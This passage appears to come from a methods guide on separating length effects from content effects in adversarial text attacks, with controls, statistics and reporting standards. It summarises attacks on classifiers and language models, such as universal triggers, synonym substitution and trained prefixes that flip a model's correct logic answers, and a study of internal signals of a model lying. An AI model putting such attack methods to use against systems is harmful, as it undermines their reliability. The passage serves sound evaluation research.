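Repetition and truncation reuse text already in the experiment, so their results depend on what that text says. A researcher can instead add new text that favours no label, compare attacks that leave the length nearly unchanged, or correct for length in the analysis, but each of these methods affects something other than length.

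### Neutral filler

To use neutral filler, a researcher writes or borrows text that should favour no label, brings it to the length of the insertion and puts it in the same place. The sentence about the cousin's photo has 15 words, and so does this one:

> I wrote this on my phone and will check it again when I get home.

Chatty first-person filler gives no evidence about damage, but the classifier may not treat it as neutral. If similar posts in the training data mostly had the label "other", the filler also pushes the classifier towards "other". Trying several unrelated fillers of the same length is a useful check. A pure length effect would be about the same for each, so large differences mean that the filler's content matters.

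A neutral phrase repeated to length avoids most of this choice. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used one in a search for internal signs that a language model is lying. The measure, residual rank, comes from the vectors that the model forms for the tokens in its input. Singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in decreasing order, give the extent of those vectors in each direction, and

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σ)

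Length affects this measure by construction. Eight vectors span at most eight directions, so an input of eight tokens scores 0 regardless of its content.

The prompts that told the model to lie were longer than the honest ones because they set up a piece of fiction. Nyoma put copies of "Note:" in front of the honest prompts until the token counts matched. On 20 geography facts, the average score for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.160 with honest prompts, 0.179 with padded honest prompts and 0.238 with prompts to lie. Padding closed about a quarter of the gap (0.019 of 0.078). The prompt to lie still scored higher for every fact.

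Length evidently explains some of the gap, although Nyoma concludes that it comes from deception and not from length. This filler probably understates the effect of length. Copies of one token produce similar vectors, which mostly extend a single direction, so varied text would probably raise residual rank more. The fiction instructions could also explain part of the remaining gap. Another experiment in *Rift* controlled for them better by using a game in both conditions. One prompt asked the model to make the user believe something false, and the other asked it to help a teammate. The prompts were nearly equal in length without padding, and the lie scored higher on all 24 facts for one model and all 11 for another.

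Padding the shorter text until it is longer than the other is a stricter test than matching their lengths. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, studied language models that often drop the information that a claim is unconfirmed when they condense notes. The models kept this information about 15 percentage points more often when it stood in a labelled field than when it stood in brackets, but the labelled version was also longer. Kwon then padded the bracketed version with irrelevant text until it was the longest note in the experiment, and this did not increase how often the information was kept. Imperfect length matching cannot explain that result, because the padded note was longer than the labelled one.

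Filler can also improve performance. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) inserted characters such as spaces, full stops and line breaks into multiple-choice questions, just before the word "Answer:". The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU with added spaces.

| Space tokens added | SmolLM2 1.7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
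|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.6 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| 64 | 43.9 | 57.0 | 67.0 | 78.2 | 82.7 |
| 256 | 43.7 | 57.8 | 67.1 | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| 1,024 | not given | not given | 64.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| 2,048 | not given | not given | 32.5 | 78.2 | 45.9 |
| 4,096 | not given | not given | 27.5 | 48.7 | 27.3 |

The same 64 spaces raised the smallest model's accuracy by 3 points but lowered the next smallest model's by 3. Jang and colleagues suggest that each extra token lets a model compute more before it answers, which would help small models most. The ability to benefit from filler seems to develop during training. In OLMo-2, whose training snapshots are public, 64 line breaks lowered accuracy on science questions early in training but raised it by about 1 point in the finished model.

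The kind of filler and its position matter too. Large numbers of a special padding token severely harmed performance in most of the models. On mathematics problems, filler after "Answer:" did much more harm than filler before it. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the model continuing the filler instead of answering.

If a filler improves the model's score, the length effect is negative. Suppose a 64-token insertion lowers SmolLM2's score from 40.6% to 35.6%. With spaces as the filler, the length effect is −3.3 points and the content effect is 8.3 points, more than the total drop of 5.0. That split makes sense only if the meaningful insertion also gives the model extra room to compute.

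### Random text

With random text, nobody has to judge whether a filler is neutral, because nobody chooses what it says. The researcher draws as many random tokens as the insertion has, preferably a new set for each text so that one unlucky draw doesn't decide the result. (Searching many random texts for the most harmful one would be an attack, not a control.)

*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* proposes this as a standard control for studies of worked examples in prompts. Such examples sometimes lower a model's accuracy, and a common explanation is that they distort its internal representation of the question. To measure the shift, the study compared the model's vector at the answer position with and without examples. But prompts with examples were five to eight times as long. The study therefore replaced the examples with random tokens of the same total length and subtracted the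 shift that these caused:

content delta = shift with examples − shift with random text

This is the same subtraction as in an insertion test, applied to a representation instead of a score.

The results come from models sorting Ukrainian news items into seven topics. For Llama 3.3 70B, the shift was 0.319 with examples and 0.252 with random text, so length accounted for 79% of it. For Granite 8B, the shifts were 0.610 and 0.087, so length accounted for 14%.

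The control changed the study's conclusion. The study had found no clear relation between the raw shift and the accuracy that models gained from examples (correlation 0.20 across ten models). For the content delta, the rank correlation was 0.65 (p = 0.043). Models whose representations changed more because of the examples' content tended to gain more accuracy, which is the opposite of what the distortion explanation predicts.

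The change is smaller than the gap between those two numbers. The paper's figure of 0.20 for the raw shift doesn't match its results table, which gives an ordinary correlation of 0.37 and a rank correlation of 0.42. For the content delta, the table gives 0.42 and 0.65. Most of the rise in the rank correlation comes from Llama 3.3 70B, which falls from fifth place to last after the subtraction. The abstract also gives length's share of the shift as 40% to 79%, but in the table it ranges from 11% to 79% and is below 40% for nine of the 12 models.

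Random tokens lack grammar and combine words that rarely appear together, so the measured effect of length includes the effect of nonsense. The paper acknowledges this and suggests shuffling the examples as a further control. For an insertion test, a researcher could shuffle the words of the insertion. The shuffled photo sentence would still contain "sky" and "lovely", so comparing it with random words would show how much harm the sentence's vocabulary does without its grammar.

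A classifier's vector can also move a long way without its label changing, so a shift in representation does not necessarily mean an error. The study tested the effect on accuracy for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 58.3% without examples, 55.9% with them, and 59.3% when the final token could not attend to them. The paper takes the one-point gain over the score without examples as a sign that added length helped, but with 204 test items that gain is two answers.

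### Equal-token perturbations

Some alterations add tokens to a text without adding words. A typo such as "expkains" for "explains" may make the tokenizer split the word into several rare tokens instead of one common one. The control text keeps the correct spelling and adds neutral words until it has as many tokens as the misspelt text.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this control with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 school arithmetic problems, changing about one word in ten.

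| Version of the problem | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 69.4% |
| Spoken fillers such as "um" added | 63 | 68.6% |
| Neutral words added to match the typos | 62 | 66.2% |
| Neighbouring keys mistyped | 62 | 64.2% |
| Adjacent letters swapped | 62 | 68.2% |

Mistyped keys lowered the score by 5.2 points, and neutral words with the same number of tokens lowered it by 3.2, which leaves only 2.0 points, or ten problems, for the misspelling itself. These figures only weakly support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the loss comes from broken-up words and not from length. Swapped letters broke up words as much as mistyped keys did, yet they lowered the score less than the neutral words. "Um" and similar fillers, which are also correctly spelt, lowered it by only 0.8 points, despite adding slightly more tokens than the neutral words.

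Their main experiment is more convincing. On 1,000 problems altered at the same rate, mistyped keys lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 51.8% and swapped letters lowered it to 42.0%, while spoken fillers raised it to 70.9%. It is unclear why the typos did so much less harm in the matched experiment. A length effect of 1 to 3 points would be small compared with losses of 18 and 28 points, so the conclusion is probably right.

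Typos damage the original text and padding doesn't, so the two conditions still differ when their token counts are equal. A better comparison applies the same damage to different parts of the text. Zhu and colleagues took arithmetic problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in the part needed for the answer or in an equally long irrelevant part. Across four models, accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the typos were in the needed part and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant part. Length can't explain the 18.5-point difference, because the two versions differ only in where the typos are.

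### Rewriting within a length limit

A researcher can also give the text generator a length limit, so the result doesn't have to be padded or cut. Leite and colleagues did this with their persuasive rewrites of factual claims, which were on average only slightly longer than the originals.

The average change in length varied widely across the 15 persuasion techniques. The limit was 20% of the original length, or about 3.5 tokens for an average claim. Seven techniques went over this limit on average, with changes ranging from 10.35 tokens added for red herrings to 8.95 removed for slogans. The limit was only an instruction in the prompt, and the model often exceeded it.

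These differences support the finding that changes in length did not predict harm. When the classifier had the correct evidence, red herrings made it accept only about 1% of the false claims it had previously rejected. Obfuscation, which slightly shortened the claims, made it accept 38% on one dataset and 15% on the other.

Under a length limit, new words must replace old ones, which can remove useful details. One false claim was that the Malaysian plover's eggs are incubated for 50 days. The obfuscated version replaced the bird's name with "the species" and the 50 days with "approximately one and a half months". This rewrite may have misled the classifier because it was vague or because it omitted the name that links the claim to its evidence, and the content effect includes both.

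Leite and colleagues also had the same language model paraphrase the claims neutrally. On one dataset, accuracy with the correct evidence fell from 94.3% to 91.2% for paraphrases and to 76.4% for persuasive claims, so rewriting alone lowered accuracy only slightly. The paraphrases were about 3.5 tokens shorter than the persuasive versions, so their lengths match only loosely.

Rewriting a claim can also change its correct label. An annotator checked 690 persuasive claims against the evidence, and Leite and colleagues dropped eight of the original 23 techniques because 80% or fewer of the claims rewritten with them kept their label. Of the claims rewritten with the other 15 techniques, 90.2% kept their label, 1.6% had it reversed and 8.2% could no longer be verified. Some of the 17.9-point drop may therefore reflect claims that no longer had a clear answer.

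Software could enforce the limit by counting tokens and rejecting any rewrite outside the range. But some claims may have no acceptable rewrite at that length, and leaving those claims out would change the set of texts under test.

### Naturally long texts

Test sets usually contain some long texts, so a researcher can check whether the classifier does badly on them. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) made an early check of this kind in *AdvExpander*. Their attack inserted modifiers into sentences, for example turning "most people" into "most people whom I interviewed". They then measured accuracy on unaltered test texts that were longer than the average successful attack.

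| Task and classifier | Average length before and after the attack | Accuracy on all originals | Accuracy on long originals | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference, BERT | 23.8 → 36.8 | 90.7% | 89.9% | 27.2% |
| Recognising paraphrased questions, RE2 | 24.1 → 46.3 | 88.6% | 95.0% | 33.0% |
| Recognising paraphrased questions, BERT | 23.8 → 50.8 | 91.3% | 96.4% | 44.2% |
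| Film reviews, BERT | 257.1 → 290.7 | 92.0% | 87.9% | 16.4% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that text length does not explain the attack's success. Their check rules out some simple explanations, such as the classifier failing on any text above a certain length. Length was already an unlikely cause for film reviews, which the attack made only 13% longer.

But a long original differs from a short original with words added. A longer damage report might read "The bridge on Mill Road collapsed this morning. Two cars fell into the river and police have closed the road." Its extra words give more evidence of damage, while the sentence about the cousin's photo gives none. If a classifier averages token scores, only the photo sentence would weaken the prediction.

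Long original texts may also differ from short ones in subject, difficulty or the mix of labels. In the table, BERT did 5 points better on long question pairs than on all pairs, but 4 points worse on long film reviews than on all reviews. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which treated length as a rough sign of a more complex case, found that language models failed much more often on longer descriptions of medical cases. Comparing texts with the same label and subject would remove some of these differences, but it would not make the extra words neutral.

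### Matching and regression

Where the texts in two conditions already vary in length, an analyst can correct for it afterwards. Matching pairs each text with one of similar length from the other condition. Regression uses all the texts and fits an equation such as

score = a + b × condition + c × log(length)

Here condition is 1 for altered texts and 0 for the others, and b is the estimated difference between them at equal length.

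Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, used both methods on the same data. They had language models write descriptions of imaginary patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. In one condition, the model received sample statements by the patient and a diagram of the psychological processes behind the symptoms. In another, it received only basic facts such as age and type of trauma. The descriptions averaged 753 words in the first condition and 682 in the second. Another language model then judged each description's content and quality.

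The matched analysis paired descriptions of the same patient that had similar word counts, which gave 4,935 pairs with a median difference of 16 words. The regression used 15,000 descriptions, including some from an intermediate condition.

| What the judge assessed | Effect size in matched pairs | Share of the effect left after regression |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful coping strategies | 0.72 | 92% |
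| Negative beliefs | 0.53 | 94% |
| Narrative quality | 0.57 | 83% |
| Clinical importance | 0.31 | 73% |
| Sense of current threat | 0.03 | 35% |

The effect size is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For the sense of threat, it was 0.27 before matching, and only about a ninth of that remained afterward.

Both methods support the effects on coping strategies and beliefs, and both cast doubt on the effect on threat, but they give different estimates of how much of the threat effect length explains. Regression assumes that log length has the same effect on the score in every condition, and its estimate is wrong if that isn't true. Matching doesn't require this assumption, but it can discard texts that have no close match. The fall from 0.27 to 0.03 may also be exaggerated, because the 0.27 came from averaging several descriptions of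 each patient, which reduces random variation and so increases the effect size.

Oren and colleagues describe the threat result as mediation, meaning that the extra information worked partly through length. The models may have used more words because they wrote more about threat, in which case controlling for length removes part of a real effect. But the numbers would look the same if the judge were more likely to find signs of threat in longer text, whatever its content. Adding neutral filler to the shorter descriptions could help separate the two explanations, since it would raise the threat score only if length itself mattered.

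Regression is harder to interpret when length rises together with another cause of errors. Zhu and colleagues analysed 4,160 cases in which a model had answered correctly before typos were introduced. On its own, a larger increase in tokens predicted more errors, with a coefficient of +0.25. When they added a measure of how much the typos had broken up words, the coefficient for tokens changed to −0.50. Typos usually raise both quantities at once, so the negative coefficient does not show that extra tokens protect a model from errors.

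Varying length on purpose doesn't isolate its effect if the content varies too. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers. For one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median length rose from 505.5 to 1,904.5 characters, and so did its scores. The researchers then adjusted the results of ten models using the slope between length and score. They acknowledge that this slope combines the effects of length and content, since a detailed answer also contains more information. The adjustment may therefore penalise a model for including relevant facts.

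Neither method works if the two conditions have no lengths in common. If every attack adds 20 words to the same set of originals, the analyst cannot separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the added length. In the product-ranking study by Yu and colleagues, length alone separated uncut attacks from honest descriptions almost perfectly, so there would have been few pairs to match. In such cases, the researcher has to create texts of equal length.

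### The controls side by side

The table lists what each method holds fixed when it works as intended, and what else it can change.

| Control | Holds fixed | Can disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | The original text, and the length and position of the insertion | The balance between labels, or the model's room to compute |
| Random text | The same, with no chosen message | Grammar and word frequency |
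| Equal-token perturbation | The number of tokens | The spelling and meaning of the original words |
| Length-constrained rewriting | The approximate length of the whole text | The original facts, and sometimes the correct label |
| Naturally long texts | Length and ordinary wording | Subject, difficulty and the amount of evidence |
| Matching on length | Length within each pair | The mix of texts, if some have no partner |
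| Regression on length | Length, if the equation fits | Real effects that work through length |

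## What a matched comparison can and cannot establish

A matched-length control compares two insertions at a single length. The effect of their content may differ at other lengths, so researchers who want to know how length and content interact have to vary both.

### A two-by-two design

The smallest design that does this has neutral and adversarial insertions, each in a short and a long version, plus the original texts. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of the original texts correctly and has these accuracies after the insertions (all the numbers are invented):

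| Inserted text | Short | Long | Loss from lengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 88% | 84% | 4 points |
| Adversarial | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
| Content effect | 10 points | 14 points | |

The content effect is 88 − 78 = 10 points for short insertions and 84 − 70 = 14 points for long ones. Lengthening costs 88 − 84 = 4 points with neutral text and 78 − 70 = 8 points with adversarial text. The amount by which one effect depends on the other factor is the interaction, and it comes out the same either way:

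(84 − 70) − (88 − 78) = (78 − 70) − (88 − 84) = 4

No single percentage of the drop is "due to length", because the interaction is not zero. Accuracy falls by 18 points between the short neutral insertion and the long adversarial one. If we lengthen the text first and then change its content, length accounts for 4 points, or 22%. If we change the content first, length accounts for 8 points, or 44%. Neither order is more correct. Averaging the two results gives 6 points, but that is only a convention for dividing up the interaction. The usual method splits the total drop from the original texts into 90 − 84 = 6 points for length and 84 − 70 = 14 for content, which counts the whole interaction as content.

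The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Statisticians often convert an accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%. On that scale, the content effect grows by 12% with length, from 0.73 for short insertions to 0.81 for long ones. Measured in percentage points, it grows by 40%. A researcher who wants to claim that content does more harm in longer insertions should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

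The 8-point loss with adversarial text reflects more than length, because a longer adversarial insertion usually also contains more harmful wording. Padding the short adversarial insertion with neutral filler to match the longer one separates the effect of length from that of harmful wording, as it does after truncation.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compares two attacks that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and the older GeneticAttack. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate, but the attacks differed both in how they searched for substitutes and in how strictly they required them to preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues used a two-by-two design, running each search method on 1,000 film-review sentences under both strict and lenient limits. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

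| Search method | Strict limits | Lenient limits |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.6 | 91.1 |
| GeneticAttack | 12.0 | 95.0 |

Loosening the limits raised success by 80.5 or 83.0 points, depending on the search method, while changing the search method made a difference of 1.4 or 3.9 points, depending on the limits. The interaction is only 2.5 points, so it hardly matters here which change is credited first. GeneticAttack's search was slightly better, so TextFooler's reported advantage came from lenient limits.

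### Sampling error and paired predictions

An accuracy of p on n texts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). In *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions*, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.718 on 955 posts with the generator's text added. The standard error is 0.015, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.69 to 0.75. The researchers averaged the generator's results over five runs, which reduces the effect of random variation in the generated text but not the uncertainty from having only 955 posts.

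Macro-F1 is noisier when one label is rare. If the classifier finds six of the nine posts about affected individuals, its recall for that label has a standard error of 0.157. The label counts for a fifth of the average recall, so it alone contributes a standard error of 0.031, twice that of accuracy.

Comparisons between insertions are more precise than these figures suggest if every insertion goes into the same texts. Some texts are easy or hard to classify whatever a researcher adds, and their effect cancels out when we compare predictions text by text. Suppose the neutral row of the invented table comes from 1,000 texts. When the longer filler replaces the short one, 70 texts go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, a net loss of 40 texts, or 4 points. The standard error of that loss is 1.0 point. It would be 1.5 points if the short and long fillers had gone into two separate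 sets of 1,000 texts.

McNemar's test asks whether such a difference could be chance. It uses only the texts on which the two predictions differ in correctness. With b texts changing in one direction and c in the other, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the statistic as

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here the test statistic is 39²/100 = 15.2, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. When b + c is small, an exact calculation is safer, and the software library *evalci* (2026) uses one when fewer than 25 texts change. With only 100 texts, the same 4-point loss might come from seven changes in one direction and three in the other. The exact p-value would be 0.34, so the test would not detect the effect.

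McNemar's test doesn't apply to F1 or to an interaction, but a paired bootstrap does:

1. Draw as many texts as the test set has, at random and with replacement, so that some texts appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the predictions for each drawn text together, one for each condition.
3. Recalculate the scores and the effect of interest.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

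Estimating an interaction takes more texts than estimating a simple effect because an interaction combines the errors of four scores. If the four cells of the invented table came from separate sets of 1,000 texts, the interaction of 4 points would have a standard error of 2.5, too large to rule out zero. Pairing the texts usually reduces that error, but not always enough to rule out zero.

Resampling only the texts ignores variation from the choice of insertion. Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, measured how often an added prefix made a language model abandon a correct answer to a logic problem. The prefixes were trained lists of vectors that the model processed as if they were tokens. In one condition, 85.4% of the answers changed. The 95% interval was 79.2% to 91.7% when Chen resampled only the logic problems, but 60.4% to 100% when Chen also resampled the prefixes. Likewise,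 an interval based on one neutral filler does not show how another filler of the same length would perform.

A matched comparison works only if the researcher can link individual predictions across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept 5,000 individual outcomes but did not link them between conditions, so its main comparison had to rely on three run averages per condition.

### Testing a claim of no length effect

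A non-significant difference is not evidence that length has no effect, as the example with 100 texts shows. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) makes the same point about claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Claims like these need an equivalence test, for which the researcher first chooses a margin m, the largest difference they would treat as negligible. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true effect is −m or lower and the other of the hypothesis that it is +m or higher. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the effect is within the margin. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −m and +m.

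Running two tests normally raises the risk of a false positive, but *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that no correction is needed here because at most one of the two hypotheses can be true. The true effect cannot be both below −m and above +m.

In the invented example with 1,000 texts, the neutral length effect has a 90% interval of 2.4 to 5.6 points. It fails an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points but passes one with a margin of 6, even though it differs significantly from zero. The researcher therefore has to choose the margin beforehand and make it smaller than any effect that would matter. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a margin of 5 points, which was as large as the smallest effect it set out to rule out, and acknowledges that passing the test was compatible with such an effect.

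The number of texts required depends on the share of texts on which the two conditions differ, d. If the true effect is zero, a test with an 80% chance of success needs about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²

With d = 10% and a margin of 2 points, a study would need 2,141 texts. With 955 texts and the same d, the smallest margin it could plan for is about 3 points.

Singh's formula uses 0.842 where it should use 1.282, so it underestimates how many items are needed. The value 0.842 would suit a single one-sided test, but here the estimate can miss on either side, so the chance of success is 60%, not the stated 80%. Using 1.282 raises the requirement in one of Singh's examples from 2,730 items to about 3,780.

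Many predictions can also change even when the average effect is small. Singh compared two compressed versions of a model on 1,000 mathematics problems and found an average difference of 0.58 points, yet 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Neutral filler could similarly change a classifier's labels for many individual texts while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged.

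Researchers who didn't set a margin can still report the smallest one that their data would have passed, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such figures as exclusion bounds, which rule out effects of that size or larger but don't establish equivalence. For example, the interval that Li and colleagues found for repeating "Acknowledged." rules out a loss of more than about 0.04, but it doesn't rule out every length effect.

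### Unequal search

An adversarial insertion is often chosen as the worst of many candidates, while the neutral filler it is compared with is usually a single draw. This selection alone can create an apparent content effect. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 84% with each of 256 fillers, and a researcher tests each filler on 100 texts. The standard error is 3.7 points, and the lowest of 256 independent results should fall about 2.8 standard errors below the mean. Measured accuracy with the worst filler would be about 74%, although its content is no more harmful than the others'.

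In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) searched for a single phrase, or trigger, that would cause errors when they put it in front of every text with a given label. They tested one classifier that judged the sentiment of film-review sentences and another that did natural language inference on the SNLI dataset, where the trigger went in front of the hypothesis. They also ran a useful control, using the most harmful of 256 random word sequences. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, with eight added words.

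| Added text | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | SNLI: follows | SNLI: neither | SNLI: contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 82.6 | 89.8 | 86.5 | 79.8 |
| Worst of 256 random sequences | 41.6 | 20.1 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 50.8 |
| Trigger found with gradients | 27.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 26.8 |

On hypotheses that follow from the premise, random sequences did as much damage as the trigger. Song and colleagues describe the success of random sequences on film reviews as limited, but they lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 62.5 points, compared with 74 for the trigger. The trigger's remaining advantage is better evidence for the gradient method than the full drop is, because both texts have eight words and were chosen from 256 candidates. The comparison still wasn't equal, because the gradient method refined each of its candidates over 1,000 steps, and Song and colleagues chose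 the trigger partly for how natural it sounded. Choosing by harm alone would have lowered accuracy on negative reviews slightly further, to 7.7%.

These random sequences don't measure the length effect either, because Song and colleagues report only the worst one and a length control needs the average. They do report an average for their own candidates on negative reviews. Accuracy with these was 23%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with about 10% for the selected trigger on the development texts. Selection therefore made the attack look considerably stronger than it would with a typical candidate.

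As part of a July 2026 study, Chen searched for neutral phrases that could change a model's correct answers. The model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from two premises, or whether three statements could all be true together. Chen selected phrases using development problems, then tested them on problems with unseen logical forms. One of the phrases was "island compass mark. silver ribbon knot. calm compass needle." Across eight searches, the selected phrases changed between 0% and 12.5% of the targeted development answers and none of the test answers.

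This suggests that the phrases' effect depended on peculiarities of a few development problems. But each test covered only six logical forms, in four wordings each. If the 24 problems were independent, zero changes would still be compatible with a true change rate of up to 12%. If the four wordings of a form always gave the same result, the limit would be 39%.

A larger search in the same work shows how much selection can exaggerate an effect. Chen tried 1,000 random vector prefixes on the development problems and kept the 20 that did best. For arguments the model had correctly judged valid, the best prefix changed 50.0% of the development answers, but the 20 changed an average of only 13.9% of the test answers.

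For a fair search, a researcher can look for harmful neutral fillers using the same method, number of classifier runs and insertion length as for the adversarial insertions. Both searches should use development texts, and the comparison should use separate test texts. The researcher should then compare the worst neutral filler with the worst adversarial insertion, but still use the average neutral filler to estimate the length effect.

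Unequal search is probably a smaller problem in the 2022 study, because its generator wrote text for each post without trying many versions against the classifier. The generator's training included a signal from the classifier, but that signal accounted for little of the harm.

### When the added words change the correct answer

Sensitivity to content is a fault only if the inserted text leaves the correct label unchanged. One of Song and colleagues' three-word triggers, "he was jailed", reduced accuracy to 0.06% on SNLI hypotheses that follow from their premise. If the premise describes a man playing a guitar on stage and the hypothesis is "a man is playing music", putting the trigger in front makes the hypothesis also state that someone went to jail, which the premise doesn't imply. A classifier that stops answering "follows" may then be right. Song and colleagues kept sentiment words out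 of their film-review triggers to avoid this problem, but they describe no such safeguard for SNLI. Some of the near-zero accuracies, including those from random sequences, may therefore reflect changes in the correct label rather than mistakes by the classifier.

Chen used logic to avoid this problem. A valid argument stays valid when premises are added, and inconsistent statements stay inconsistent when more are added. In the main experiments, Chen therefore tried only to change a model's answer from "valid" to "invalid" or from "inconsistent" to "consistent". Neither change would be justified even if the model treated the prefix as extra premises.

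For most tasks, people have to check the labels. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, did this for three attacks that replace words in short business reviews. For each attack, they sampled 50 altered texts whose classifier label had changed. They showed raters only the altered text and asked whether its sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell. The table gives the percentage of raters' answers in each category for the stronger of two attack settings.

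| Text | Same sentiment as the original label | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 86 | 6 | 7 |
| TextFooler | 69 | 21 | 10 |
| HotFlip | 57 | 27 | 15 |
| TYC | 33 | 33 | 34 |

A fifth to a third of the answers gave the opposite sentiment, so the classifier may have been right in many of the cases counted as errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment. Inserting text can also reverse it, since adding "not" to a review may be enough.

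Morris and colleagues instead asked people whether the changes preserved the text's meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. When they tightened TextFooler's limits on substitutions until people roughly agreed on average, its success rate on business reviews fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. Most of the classifier's apparent weakness depended on substitutions that people would not accept.

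Asking whether the meaning stayed the same suits synonym attacks better than insertions. An insertion is supposed to add meaning. The sentence about the cousin's photo adds facts, but the bridge post is still a damage report. The label can also change while the meaning stays the same. In an example from Morris and colleagues, replacing "why" with "wherefore" would matter for a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. People who check insertions should therefore choose a label from the classifier's own list.

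*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) studies how strongly people suspect that a computer has altered a sentence. In one example, five of ten judges thought an untouched film review was computer-altered, and five of ten thought the same of its altered version. These votes show how genuine each review looked, but they don't show whether the two reviews express the same opinion. The raters in the 2022 study also judged only realism.

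A label check should cover a random sample from every condition, including neutral insertions and texts the classifier got right. Checking only the classifier's errors would find changed labels that made right answers count as errors, but miss those that made wrong answers count as correct. The raters shouldn't know which condition a text comes from.

We can then use the results to correct the content effect. Suppose the long insertions in the invented example went into 1,000 texts, and the adversarial version changed the correct label of 60. By the old labels, the classifier got 50 of these 60 right with neutral filler and 5 with adversarial text. Without the 60 texts, accuracy is 790/940 = 84.0% with neutral filler and 695/940 = 73.9% with adversarial text, so the content effect falls from 14 points to about 10.

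### Conclusions and reporting

A valid content effect shows that the wording matters, but the inserted text may simply push every text towards one label without affecting how the classifier handles the evidence. Instead of adding a prefix, Chen gave one answer a fixed bonus in the model's scores. This changed 75% to 78% of the targeted answers without harming any cases where the correct answer was already the favoured one. Scores for each label can reveal such a push, which an average over all labels may hide.

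The table gives the strongest conclusion that each design permits, provided that the added words keep the correct label.

| Design | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| Original text against adversarial insertion | The insertion lowers performance, through its length, its content or both. |
| Insertions matched by repetition or truncation | Length alone does not explain the differences between these insertions. |
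| Adversarial insertion against one neutral filler of equal length | The adversarial text does more harm than this filler. |
| Adversarial insertion against many neutral fillers of equal length | The content effect does not depend on one choice of filler. |
| Two-by-two design | Content and length have the measured effects at these two lengths, with an interaction of the measured size. |
| Neutral filler with an equivalence test | The length effect is smaller than the stated margin, for this filler and length. |
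| Equal search for both kinds of text, scored on new texts | Adversarial content does more harm than the same search can achieve with neutral text. |

Published studies often leave out what readers need to check such conclusions. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and none released the individual results for the tasks in question. Singh's proposed standard asks for both, along with a paired test, the number of changed answers and the sample size required. For an insertion test, a study should report:

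- the number of words and tokens added in each condition, with their spread and position, and any text lost to the input limit
- the full text of the fillers, or the rule that produced them, and the score with each
- scores for every condition, including the original texts, both overall and by label
- how many predictions changed in each direction, with intervals for the effects and the interaction
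- the margin behind any claim of no length effect, and whether the researchers set it in advance
- the number of candidates and classifier runs behind each insertion, and which texts guided the selection
- the share of texts in each condition that kept their correct label, according to people who did not know the condition
- the individual predictions, with an identifier that links each text across conditions
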